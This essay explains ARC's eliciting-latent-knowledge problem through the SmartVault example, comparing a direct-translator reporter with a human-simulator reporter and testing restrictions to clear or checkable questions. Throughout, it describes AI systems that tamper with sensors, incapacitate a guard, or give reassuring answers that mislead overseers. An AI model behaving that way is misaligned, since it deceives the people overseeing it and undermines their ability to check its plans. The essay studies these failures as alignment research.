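# Whether restricting latent-knowledge elicitation to familiar situations removes the human-simulator problem

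## The diamond in the vault and the two reporters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its observable outputs do not show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a way to train a model to answer questions honestly, but kept finding that training might instead produce a model that answers with whatever people would believe. They considered only a "narrow" version of the problem, with plain questions that have clear answers, and could still describe a possible failure for every method they tried. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) still treats the problem as open.

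Whether confining the problem to familiar questions makes it much easier depends on how the unwanted model arises, which ARC explained with a story about a vault.

### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from theft. It has many sensors and actuators (devices it uses to act on the world). Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

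The core of that system is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge these forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good.

People can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. Anyone can still look at the forecast and see whether a diamond appears on the pedestal. A sequence nobody can follow may end in that picture because the vault stopped the thief, or because somebody swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The forecast earns the same rating either way, so the search does not favor actually protecting the diamond.

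Adding cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors as a precaution but do not rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all and because they would rather not live with an AI that keeps searching for ways around each new sensor. They count a guard sent to look as one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also do not trust everyone to refrain from building systems that choose incomprehensible plans, because such systems may be very effective.

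They propose to use information that the predictor already has. Suppose a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image. The predictor's calculation must then account for the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would be wrong. This is roughly what "knowing" means in ELK. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps the model predict well.

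### Training on easy questions

To get at that information, ARC adds a second output branch, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares all the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it answers questions in ordinary language. If it answers "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

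Training examples are hard to find for the complicated plans, because people do not know the right answers and would often label them wrongly. ARC's baseline strategy therefore trains the reporter only on scenes where people are confident of what happened. In these scenes, a weak AI operates the vault with actions simple enough for a viewer to follow. It sometimes tries to tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that everyone notices. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these scenes will still do so when the full-strength system produces scenes that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into human terms.

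### Two ways to answer the same question

How the hope could fail depends on what happens inside the predictor and inside the people who label the scenes. ARC models both as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, drawn as nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first variable's value. The predictor's net might contain nodes for large facts (whether the diamond is in the room) or tiny ones (the voltage on a wire). The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes' values, and reads off the probable future footage.

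People have their own net, with different nodes. When they label a training scene, they see the actions and the footage from before and after them. They use these to infer the values of the other nodes, then look up the node the question is about.

Write *v₁* for the earlier footage, *a* for the actions, *v₂* for the later footage and *z* for everything the predictor has inferred about the scene. Let *D* be the human node for the diamond's whereabouts. Two quite different reporters can fill in *D*:

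- The direct translator computes *D* = *f*(*z*), where *f* converts the predictor's picture of the world into the human concept.
- The human simulator computes *P*ₕ(*D* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*), the probabilities that a person would assign after seeing the footage and the actions.

In an easy scene, a thief lifts the diamond off the pedestal in full view of the camera and walks out. Suppose the predictor's net has a node for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human node *D* takes values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points, checks which value of *D* covers that location, sets *D* to "inside a robber's pack", and answers "no". The human simulator carries over only the footage and the actions, works out that a person would see an empty pedestal and conclude that the thief has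 the diamond, and also answers "no".

Now the full-strength system chooses the actions. By a route that no viewer could reconstruct, a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and carries off the real one. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of an undisturbed diamond because its net includes the screen. The direct translator goes through the points as before, finds the diamond in the thief's pack, and answers "no". The human simulator also works as before, computing what a person would conclude from footage of the diamond on its pedestal, and answers "yes".

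Each reporter follows the same procedure in both scenes. The human simulator never computes where the diamond is, but this matters only in the second scene. If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing by asking questions, because any plan that would deceive a human viewer also gets a reassuring answer, and the search can again favor such plans. Researchers still use this contrast; for example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying standards of oversight, explains latent knowledge with the same two reporters.

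### Why the training data cannot decide

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall short of the labels. For a reporter *r* and *n* training examples one can write the loss as

*L*(*r*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*r*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* is a scene together with a question, *yᵢ* is the label a person gave, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. Assume that the labels are perfect and that the predictor has understood every training scene. Then each *yᵢ* is both the truth and what a person believes. The direct translator outputs the truth, the human simulator outputs the belief, and the two sums agree term by term.

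Perfect labels are the most favorable assumption for the baseline strategy. When a person mislabels a scene, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss of the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling errors aside because the problem remains without them.

When the two reporters have equal losses, which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to settle on one solution over another when both fit the data. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, and nobody has shown which reporter it would find. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a lay account of the problem, compares the choice to flipping a coin. That may overstate the uncertainty, since the inductive bias could be strong and favor the direct translator, but nothing in the baseline strategy ensures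 that it does.

Countless other reporters fit the training data. One answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it outputs "banana". Christiano and colleagues ignore such cases because they expect regularization to exclude them, through penalties or other devices that steer training away from contrived solutions. The human simulator is harder to dismiss as contrived because it reproduces the process behind each label, in which a person watched the footage and wrote down a conclusion. In this respect it describes the data better than the direct translator does.

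The remaining options are to collect data on which the reporters give different answers, or to add a regularizer that favors the direct translator even when they agree. ARC tried several versions of each.

### Builder and breaker

ARC examined every proposal through a game between two roles, a builder and a breaker, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world and the model might be, in which the strategy could fail. The builder then says what reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder may ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs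 a new strategy. The vault story is one round of this game, and the breaker won it.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the breaker's counterexample must involve a model that understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information to know that the answer is wrong. A fake diamond on the pedestal meets all three conditions, even though the theft itself may be beyond anyone's comprehension. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra argued that a thief might use technology that no one could explain to the owner within the training budget, but the owner would still understand perfectly well that the diamond was gone.

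It must also be possible to make a story more precise on demand. To show that theirs would hold up, Christiano and colleagues rebuilt it in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imaginary humans see only counts of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of objects, one of which has size five and moves diagonally. The direct translator searches the predicted grid for the object's pattern of cells. The human simulator works out what the humans would infer from the counts. In this toy world, it is clear what a correct translation would be, and both reporters can be written as short programs.

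### Why a possible failure is enough

Under ARC's worst-case standard, a strategy is ruled out if it fails on a predictor that could work in the way the breaker describes, however unlikely anyone is to train such a predictor. The vault round therefore shows that the baseline strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for proposals that followed the report, states that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

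Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard mainly because they worry about methods that depend on people being able to outwit the AI. Such a method may work until systems overtake people in some crucial domain and then quickly fail, perhaps with little warning and no time to develop another. They want a method that keeps working however capable models become and whatever they learn. They also argue that this harder target could be easier to work toward, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The researcher can also use very simple cases, since a worst-case method has to handle those too. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

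The standard allows a breaker to tell strange stories, but not stories that are inconsistent or conflict with what is known about the world. Christiano's essay *My research methodology*, to which the report refers for its method, gives an example. He describes a failure story in which an AI predicts events by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story did not hold up, because the computer running the simulation would itself have to be part of what it simulated in detail. He then repaired it by supposing a model that was merely lower-level than human thinking, or alien to it, and the difficulty came back.

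An obvious objection is that no real neural network is a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and expect any real predictor to be a mess of heuristics, partial models and methods nobody has thought of. Part of their reply restates the standard that a strategy must work on a Bayes-net predictor because such a predictor is possible. That won't persuade a reader who rejects the standard, but their other arguments don't depend on it. A realistic predictor would probably do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and a training method would have to cope with that part too. They also think it would be odd for a method to succeed on messy predictors and fail on a tidy one, where it is clear what an honest reporter should compute. They had also tried other simple models and found similar counterexamples. ARC mentions one of these models in its call for proposals, a predictor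 that draws deductions from premises generated by a neural network.

The argument that mess would not help matters most here, and it rests on judgment. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. He argues that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to interpret, but less likely to be easy to interpret throughout. The report does allow that mess could change when the problem starts. In a deliberately crude illustration, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works on pure Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters and on realistic models of up to a trillion, because most of a realistic model's parameters would not belong to any single Bayes net.

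## Three meanings of restricting to familiar situations

The vault's owner could restrict ELK to familiar situations by limiting what she asks, how much a reporter has to learn, or where she relies on its answers.

Under the clear-question restriction, people ask only questions they already understand, and only in cases where the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies when a thief has taken the diamond out of the room, however he did it.

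Under the few-questions restriction, developers train a reporter to answer one question or a small class of questions. For example, it might report only where diamonds are. The situations it has to handle can still be as unfamiliar as they would be without the restriction.

Under the checkable-case restriction, people use the reporter only where they can work out the right answer themselves. The owner would ask about the diamond only when she could follow a plan's actions from beginning to end.

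The clear-question and checkable-case restrictions are easy to confuse because the training scenes in the vault story satisfy both. Once the full-strength system chooses the actions, the question is still clear, but nobody can check the answer. The human simulator answers incorrectly in exactly these cases.

### What ARC means by "narrow"

Christiano and colleagues mean the clear-question restriction. In the section on their research method, they call their version of ELK "narrow" because it concerns unambiguously wrong answers to straightforward questions about the world. They set aside tricky border cases and deeply confusing situations, and state that their report deals only with this version.

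An appendix gives a fuller definition, which requires that the question already mean something to the person asking it and that the right answer be unambiguous "to someone who understood what was happening in the world". This informed person is hypothetical, so neither the owner nor anyone else watching the footage needs to know what happened or have any way of finding out. The owner may be quite sure that the diamond is safe, and the case still falls within narrow elicitation if learning the facts would make her say that it is gone.

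The events behind a case can therefore be incomprehensible, as long as the final fact is familiar. Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that most of their counterexamples involve events people may not be able to follow.

Narrow elicitation does not require the reporter to teach people new concepts, or to mention important events they have no way to ask about. If the owner asks how the thief got in and the true answer involves technology she cannot understand, Christiano and colleagues would accept "by chance", or a statement that something beyond her comprehension had happened. They also place "How good are the consequences of this action?" far outside the narrow version, although it is the natural question to ask an AI that chooses between plans.

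They give two reasons for the restriction. The first is that it makes sense to start with the narrow problem, even if a harder one will need solving later. The second is that they think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They suggest that most readers focus on the first reason, which does not depend on the second.

The restriction makes ARC's goal less ambitious than that of earlier work on ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones so that a goal stated in human terms still makes sense to the AI. According to Christiano and colleagues, that work often highlighted edge cases and looked for a translation robust enough to evaluate actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC hopes for good answers only in cases as straightforward as sensor tampering, and it considered calling its report "narrow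 ontology identification". It also sets aside model splintering, the related problem of carrying a goal over from one model of the world to another. Work on that problem starts from a partial translation between the models, which would already be enough for ARC's purposes.

When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions, it similarly described the goal as getting models to honestly answer "straightforward" questions that have an unambiguous right answer the model knows.

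### What the breaker has to show

The restriction works through three conditions that Christiano and colleagues set out for the breaker: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong.

A model understands a term if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies what the term means. For example, would a diamond's owner say it was still in the room if a thief had it in his pocket but had not yet left the building? A model that can predict her answer to this and many similar questions understands the phrase "in the room", so the builder cannot blame a false answer from the model on a misunderstanding.

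A wrong answer is unambiguous when the question concerns something concrete that people can easily understand, and the case is a central example of its kind. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with the real one is a central example of an undetectable robbery, but replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years is not. Christiano and colleagues judge counterexamples by informal criteria, including that the question is clear in the relevant training examples as well as in the test case, and that the true and false answers are far apart. If both answers are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them should be large compared with the uncertainty.

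The condition about knowledge is the hardest to make precise. The breaker's case is strongest when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. One of ARC's informal tests compares how well the model's predictions do in the actual world with how well they would have done if its false answer had been true. For example, the thief's screen might cause a flicker in the footage too faint for any viewer to notice, and the predictor might forecast that flicker. The forecast is accurate because the screen is there, and it would have been worse if the real diamond had been on its pedestal. If the reporter says that the diamond is on the pedestal, its answer conflicts with information that improved the prediction.

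The human simulator can fail even in a case that meets all three conditions. Christiano and colleagues observe that it answers incorrectly no matter how straightforward the question is or how well the predictor understands the world and human language. The simulator reproduces a human's beliefs, and simplifying the question does not make those beliefs more accurate.

The clear-question restriction thus rules out many arguments about whether a failure counts, but it does not remove the vault counterexample. Christiano and colleagues had no strategy that left only debatable failures, though they would still value one. With such a strategy, someone reading the model's answers might sometimes wonder whether it had made a mistake but would never find a definite one.

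### A mistaken observer and an unsettled question

A comment under ARC's announcement of the report separates two difficulties that are easy to confuse. In the first, the person labeling the data has misleading evidence. The camera misses part of what is happening, so the person labels a bad outcome as good because it looks good. In the second, the world has become so strange that the facts do not settle the question, and people would have to think further about what the answer ought to be.

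Cotra replied that ARC was setting the second difficulty aside, but that a theft using incomprehensible technology still belongs to the first. Christiano also accepted the distinction and said ARC was working on the problem of misleading evidence. Xu was less sure that the two could be separated. He said that ARC did want correct answers about diamonds no matter how alien the world became, because the world might change much faster than people could understand it. Clear answers could then help give people surroundings they understood, where they could think through the harder questions.

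Their replies are consistent if we distinguish strangeness from ambiguity. Christiano suggested calling a particular property ambiguous or unambiguous in a given state of the world, instead of sorting whole states into those people understand and those they do not. He imagined two rooms, one normal and one crazy. Questions about the normal room are easy whatever is happening in the other, although in reality the strange and ordinary parts of a situation would be much more mixed up. He thought that most strange states could still be translated into human concepts. The translation would lose some details that matter for prediction, and those details would look like noise to people, perhaps very surprising noise.

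Another exchange in the comments on ARC's post bears on the restriction to cases people can check. Xu had written that there is no ambiguity about whether a state really contains a diamond, but there is about whether a person could detect it, since there might be a fake diamond or tiny robots filtering what people see. Ramana Kumar doubted that both could be true, because people allowed to make any observation could disable the robots and then look. He granted that some observations might be impossible because nobody could take the steps they require.

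Christiano answered that one can easily construct examples where the diamond's location is unambiguous but no sequence of human actions would reveal it. One can describe a simple toy universe, identify which of its features give rise to people's beliefs about diamonds, and say whether those features are present in a given situation. ARC's Game of Life world seems to be such a universe, since its inhabitants see only cell counts while an outsider can inspect every cell. If Christiano is right, a question can be clear even in situations where people could never check the answer.

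Charlie Steiner objected to the idea that clear answers exist in the world independently of people. Whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds. If an AI searches hard enough for plans that score well, it may find cases where the answer depends on the details of human thinking. Steiner did not object to choosing a set of judgments on which people are basically competent and eliciting knowledge relevant to those. He worried about assuming, until something went wrong, that people were competent at every judgment of interest.

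Christiano conceded elsewhere in the discussion that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". He felt comfortable using the idea to judge particular counterexamples because the existing ones were far from borderline, but he welcomed disagreement on the point. This reasoning defends the vault story well, since a thief has the diamond in his pack. But a builder who claimed to have solved narrow ELK would also need some account of how far the clear cases extend, so Steiner's objection would matter much more there.

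### One thousand plans

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the choice of restriction. Suppose the SmartVault considers 1,000 plans, the predictor understands what would happen under each, and the owner always asks, "Is the diamond in the room?"

- For 900 plans, she can follow every action and work out the right answer.
- For 60 plans, she cannot follow the actions. The diamond is gone, but the forecast footage shows it on the pedestal, and she believes the footage.
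- For 40 plans, the case is borderline. The original diamond's atoms have slowly given way to others, say, and even someone who knew every detail could reasonably hesitate over the answer.

The direct translator answers correctly for all of the first 960 plans. The human simulator answers correctly for 900 of them but wrongly answers "yes" for the 60 hidden thefts. Neither is scored on the borderline plans, because those have no agreed answer.

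| Invented example | Plans that count | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear-question restriction | 960 | 960 right (100%) | 900 right (93.75%) |
| Checkable-case restriction | 900 | 900 right (100%) | 900 right (100%) |

The clear-question and checkable-case restrictions differ here only in how they treat the 60 hidden thefts. The clear-question restriction includes them because a fully informed person would say "no" without hesitation, while the checkable-case restriction excludes them because the owner cannot work out the answer. Both exclude the borderline plans.

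A score of 93.75 percent understates the risk, because the vault does not pick its plans at random. Suppose also that plans simple enough to follow rarely stop a skilled thief, so that the thief visibly gets away with the diamond in 870 of the 900 checkable plans and the diamond stays in the vault in the other 30. Leaving the borderline plans aside, the direct translator answers "yes" for 30 plans, all of them good, while the human simulator answers "yes" for 90, of which 60 are thefts. If the vault chose at random among those 90, an owner who accepted any plan with a reassuring answer would lose the diamond two times out of three. A search that favored the most convincing footage might do worse.

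The few-questions restriction already applies here, because the owner asks only about the diamond. It does not change either reporter's answers. It could help only in training, by making the direct translator easier to find, which is why Christiano and colleagues considered training on one precise question. They thought even one trustworthy answer might help, since developers could then train a general reporter that had to agree with it.

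### The price of staying with checkable plans

Under the checkable-case restriction, the human simulator is harmless because the owner never relies on it where her own judgment would fail. She also learns nothing from either reporter that she could not have worked out herself, though using one might save her a lot of time.

The invented example understates the drawback because it includes no plan that protects the diamond but is too complicated to follow. Such plans are the reason for building the SmartVault. Both reporters would correctly answer "yes" to them, but the owner would have to reject them along with the hidden thefts.

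She would also need a reliable way to tell which plans are checkable. She can't rely on her own confidence, because she is confident about the 60 thefts too. She needs a stricter rule, such as accepting a plan only if she understands what each action does, and she has to apply it before the footage reassures her.

Some people would accept these costs, at least for a time. Christiano and colleagues describe two beliefs they find among people who are generally optimistic about alignment. One is that ELK will be easy in practice. The other is that developers can get by for now with weaker AIs, trained through methods that break a task into pieces people can understand. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. These AIs could then help people reach a more stable position, perhaps by solving alignment themselves. This second belief amounts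 to adopting the checkable-case restriction temporarily.

The vault counterexample does not refute that policy, because the policy keeps people away from cases where the two reporters disagree. ARC doubts that everyone would stick to it when incomprehensible plans may work much better. That doubt depends on a prediction about competition between developers, which could be wrong. Christiano and colleagues also report that nobody they had spoken to was content to leave the problem unsolved forever if it proved real. They imagine AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania while people cannot tell whether it makes tiny drones intended to kill everyone.

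However, AI assistance might help a person understand plans that she could not have followed alone. Some of the 60 hidden thefts would then be added to the 900 plans whose outcomes she can work out.

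## Counterexamples to better training data

The human simulator does well under the baseline strategy because it reproduces viewers' conclusions. It would do worse than the direct translator on a scene that viewers misjudge but somebody else can label correctly.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to produce such scenes. Each lets people label more of what the vault can do, but the breaker responds to each with a more capable bad reporter.

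### An operator who tries to fool the observer

The builder's first idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool an observer. The operator, who knows the plan's purpose, then labels the scene.

Suppose a person looking for software vulnerabilities in the camera could think of a hundred. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. If both choose their three at random, the observer has a 3 percent chance of thinking of the vulnerability the operator used, so a reporter that simulates the observer would contradict the operator's label in about 97 percent of such scenes.

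The gap can be much wider. Christiano and colleagues point out that an operator could write and encrypt a text that an equally clever observer would need exponential time to recover. The direct translator avoids most of these errors, although it will also answer wrongly if the operator fools the predictor.

However, the operator still plans using the human Bayes net, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. The breaker therefore describes a reporter that reasons within the human net far more thoroughly than any person does. It checks all hundred vulnerabilities, finds number 9, and agrees with the operator. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so the reporter only does the best inference it can.

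Christiano and colleagues argue that this reporter would fail on difficult training scenes only where the direct translator also fails. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter making its best effort should be able to identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator can't report it either. They acknowledge some subtleties about how hard the inference is, but their argument implies that no training scene favors the direct translator.

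The two reporters disagree once the full-strength system finds an attack that is not among the hundred. Suppose it takes actions that corrupt the camera's working memory (RAM) under conditions that look harmless, through transistor physics that no human understands. The best-effort reporter checks every possibility in the human net, finds nothing wrong, and answers that the diamond is safe. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, because the predictor's model of the world includes the corruption.

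A builder might reply that the training labels came from operators who understood their own plans, so the reporter should assume that whoever chose these actions understood them too. But a human operator who found this attack would almost certainly have found it by luck, and would be as surprised as the observer. Christiano and colleagues concede that luck is not the most likely explanation for such actions, but they find it plausible that a reporter would generalize by assuming luck, because nothing so improbable occurs in training. The most likely explanation might be worse, for instance that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

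The clear-question restriction does not rule out this counterexample, because whether the diamond is in the room is still a clear question even though the physics behind the attack is unfamiliar.

Under the checkable-case restriction, by contrast, the counterexample no longer applies, and the best-effort reporter is useful. It can find vulnerability 9 for an owner who could have found it herself but would not have thought to look.

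### AI assistants that extend human understanding

The builder can respond by teaching people about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants might speed this up enough for human understanding to keep pace with the predictor's.

The assistants could mislead people too. Debate and iterated amplification are two proposals for preventing this. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from AI systems that handle parts of each question, and a new system learns from the combined answers. Neither method is fully worked out. Christiano and colleagues still assume that such methods succeed and that the assistants honestly describe what they discover, because Christiano had studied the obstacles and thought the most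 severe ones would remain even then.

An operator who has learned about the memory attack can stage it and label the result. The previous bad reporter then gives an answer that contradicts the label, however good its inference is, because the original human Bayes net does not include the attack.

The breaker replies that there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent and science to need the same effort to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent keeps any change that improves the predictor's forecasts, while science extends the human net only through changes that people understand.

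Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Training a more powerful successor might cost much less than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists might then get their best predictions from large networks while understanding nothing about them except that the predictions are good.

### The limit on computation

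This reply is strong because ARC wants a competitive solution, meaning one that adds only a little computation to training. Christiano and colleagues call the same system trained without the solution the unaligned benchmark. If training the benchmark takes *C* units of computation and the solution adds *E*(*C*), they would ideally like *E* to grow more slowly than *C*, so that the extra computation needed for honesty becomes a smaller fraction of *C* as systems get larger. The finished system should also run about as fast as the benchmark and do its original task about as well. Otherwise, they fear, developers would have an economic reason to deploy the benchmark instead.

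Suppose, with invented figures, that the benchmark uses 100 units of computation and the builder may use 5 more, but assisted science would need 300 to teach people everything the predictor knows. The new bad reporter then does its best inference in the best human-understandable net that people can reach with those 5 units. As far as people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it still misses an attack that relies on knowledge outside that net.

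If the builder could use 300 units, people would learn about the attack and the counterexample would fail. The counterexample therefore depends on the budget and on the claim that science sometimes needs more resources than gradient descent to learn the same thing. Christiano and colleagues call that claim only plausible. A builder could refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with comparable resources. But the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether a certain experiment would reveal the missing fact, and Christiano and colleagues did not see how a builder would expose a contradiction in those answers.

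The clear-question restriction might reduce the amount of science that people need, because they only have to learn enough to tell that the footage is false, not everything the predictor knows. That could help in many cases, but the breaker may choose an attack for which learning even that much would exceed the limit on computation. The question about the diamond is as clear as before, so the counterexample still holds. A developer could escape it by doing the extra science, but that would mean giving up the limit on computation, which is separate from the restriction to clear questions.

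Better data would still help. In the earlier invented vault example, 60 of the 1,000 plans hide a theft. Suppose 35 of these use weaknesses people could have thought of, 15 use facts that assisted science would uncover within its budget, and 10 use facts that it would not. The diamond really stays in the vault in 30 of the plans whose outcomes the owner can check. With borderline plans left out, the reporters compare as follows.

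| Reporter (invented example) | Hidden thefts it reveals | Plans it calls safe | Share of those that are thefts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human simulator | 0 | 90 | 67% |
| Best-effort inference in the original human net | 35 | 55 | 45% |
| Best-effort inference in the extended human net | 50 | 40 | 25% |
| Direct translator | 60 | 30 | 0% |

An owner who picked at random among the reassuring answers would be much better off with the extended net. But the remaining 25 percent depends on how many plans the vault considers. A system that searched more widely for footage that looks good might find many more thefts that rely on facts nobody has learned.

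### Adopting the Bayes net that predicts best

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn, perhaps people could adopt what it finds. Imitative generalization is a speculative method for doing this. It searches over possible changes to the human Bayes net. A model learns to predict how people, with AI assistants, would forecast events if they made a given change, and the search looks for the change that would give them the best forecasts. A penalty discourages changes that people consider improbable. In symbols, the search looks for the change *z* that maximizes

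log *P*ₕ(*z*) + Σ log *P*ₕ(*vᵢ* | *cᵢ*, *z*).

The first term measures how probable people find the change. In the second term, *vᵢ* is the later footage of scene *i*, and *cᵢ* is the earlier footage together with the actions. The sum measures how well people would predict the later footage after adopting *z*.

Christiano and colleagues again assume that people can overcome the technical difficulties. People would then get the best net that the computation budget can find, including whatever it contains about transistors and memory. An operator could use it to stage attacks that assisted science would not have discovered in time, and the labels would expose the previous bad reporter.

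The builder hopes that the change will improve people's model of transistors while leaving nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such nodes. It might also keep a node called "diamond" but change its meaning, which could be worse because people might not notice. Someone using this net could predict the footage very well but have no idea how to label the diamond's location.

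Ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts an AI uses to model the world and those humans use. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching these concepts ontology identification. They treat it as the special case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

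The standard example is an AI that thinks in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects and fluids. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely to occur in practice. If it did occur, they think science might compete unusually well with gradient descent, and the right translation might be fairly easy to identify. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours, for example by forecasting society from alien principles that don't refer to what individual people believe or want.

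"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats messy mismatches between an AI's concepts and human ones as the most worrying kind, because people might not be able to describe them in terms of higher or lower levels. It cites the large language models of 2021 as a possible sign of this, since researchers could recognize some of their internal structure but much of it remained obscure. The paper considers it possible that these models mostly used human concepts that nobody had located yet, and equally possible that some of their thinking was quite alien.

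Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the possible meanings. Researchers also find apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and can merge parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that shared concepts are, to a large extent, the default. If so, a net with no representation of diamonds should be uncommon. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the breaker needs only a possible case, but this evidence deserves considerable weight in estimating how often ELK will fail.

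### Unclear translations and clear ones

The clear-question restriction removes part of this counterexample, namely the mismatches where nobody could say what the right translation would be. The people in ARC's Game of Life world use the name "D" for the object of size five that moves diagonally, which corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. But they also have a catch-all category, "active", for things whose cell counts vary in ways they cannot explain. If two of them could see every cell, they might well disagree about whether some group of cells was active.

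A breaker cannot use such a disagreement against a reporter, because no answer would be unambiguously wrong. This matters because Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what the translating functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their rough idea is that the predictor's net and the human net both correspond to reality in some way, and that the direct translator combines those two correspondences. They work with cases where the intended translation is clear. If a strategy handled all of those, they could look for cases where it is unclear.

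The breaker can still use D as a counterexample. Anyone who could see the cells and knew which pattern makes a D could say whether one was present, but people who have just adopted a net of cells do not know that pattern. If they fell back on the baseline strategy, training might again produce the human simulator, or more precisely a reporter that does its best inference in the best net people understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that this returns the builder to the original problem.

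The diamond in the vault is like D in this respect. Restricting the questions means the builder doesn't have to decide what "active" means in terms of cells, but he still has to find the diamond in a net that has no node for it.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about when one agent's concepts must be expressible in another's. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Both variables must satisfy mediation, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once the hidden variable is fixed. Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are each enough on their own to determine it.

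Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. Any sizable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant chunk.

Their theorem is that Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, exactly when Λᴬ is a natural latent. The argument is short:

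- Everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common has to pass through Λᴮ. Since Λᴬ can be computed from either part, it is something they have in common, and Λᴮ must determine it.
- In the other direction, Bob might simply use *X*₁ as his hidden variable, or *X*₂. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if each part determines it.

An ordinary diamond in a vault affects many separate parts of the world, such as the footage, the weight on the pedestal and what a jeweler would find on inspecting it. Suppose the vault's owner and the predictor agree about two of these parts, and either part alone is enough to tell where the diamond is. Then the predictor's variables must contain the diamond's location. This gives some reason to expect that familiar objects have translations even in strange nets.

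A hidden theft is harder because the footage no longer shows where the diamond is. The theorem has an approximate version, but it averages errors over all scenes. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then Λᴮ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ.

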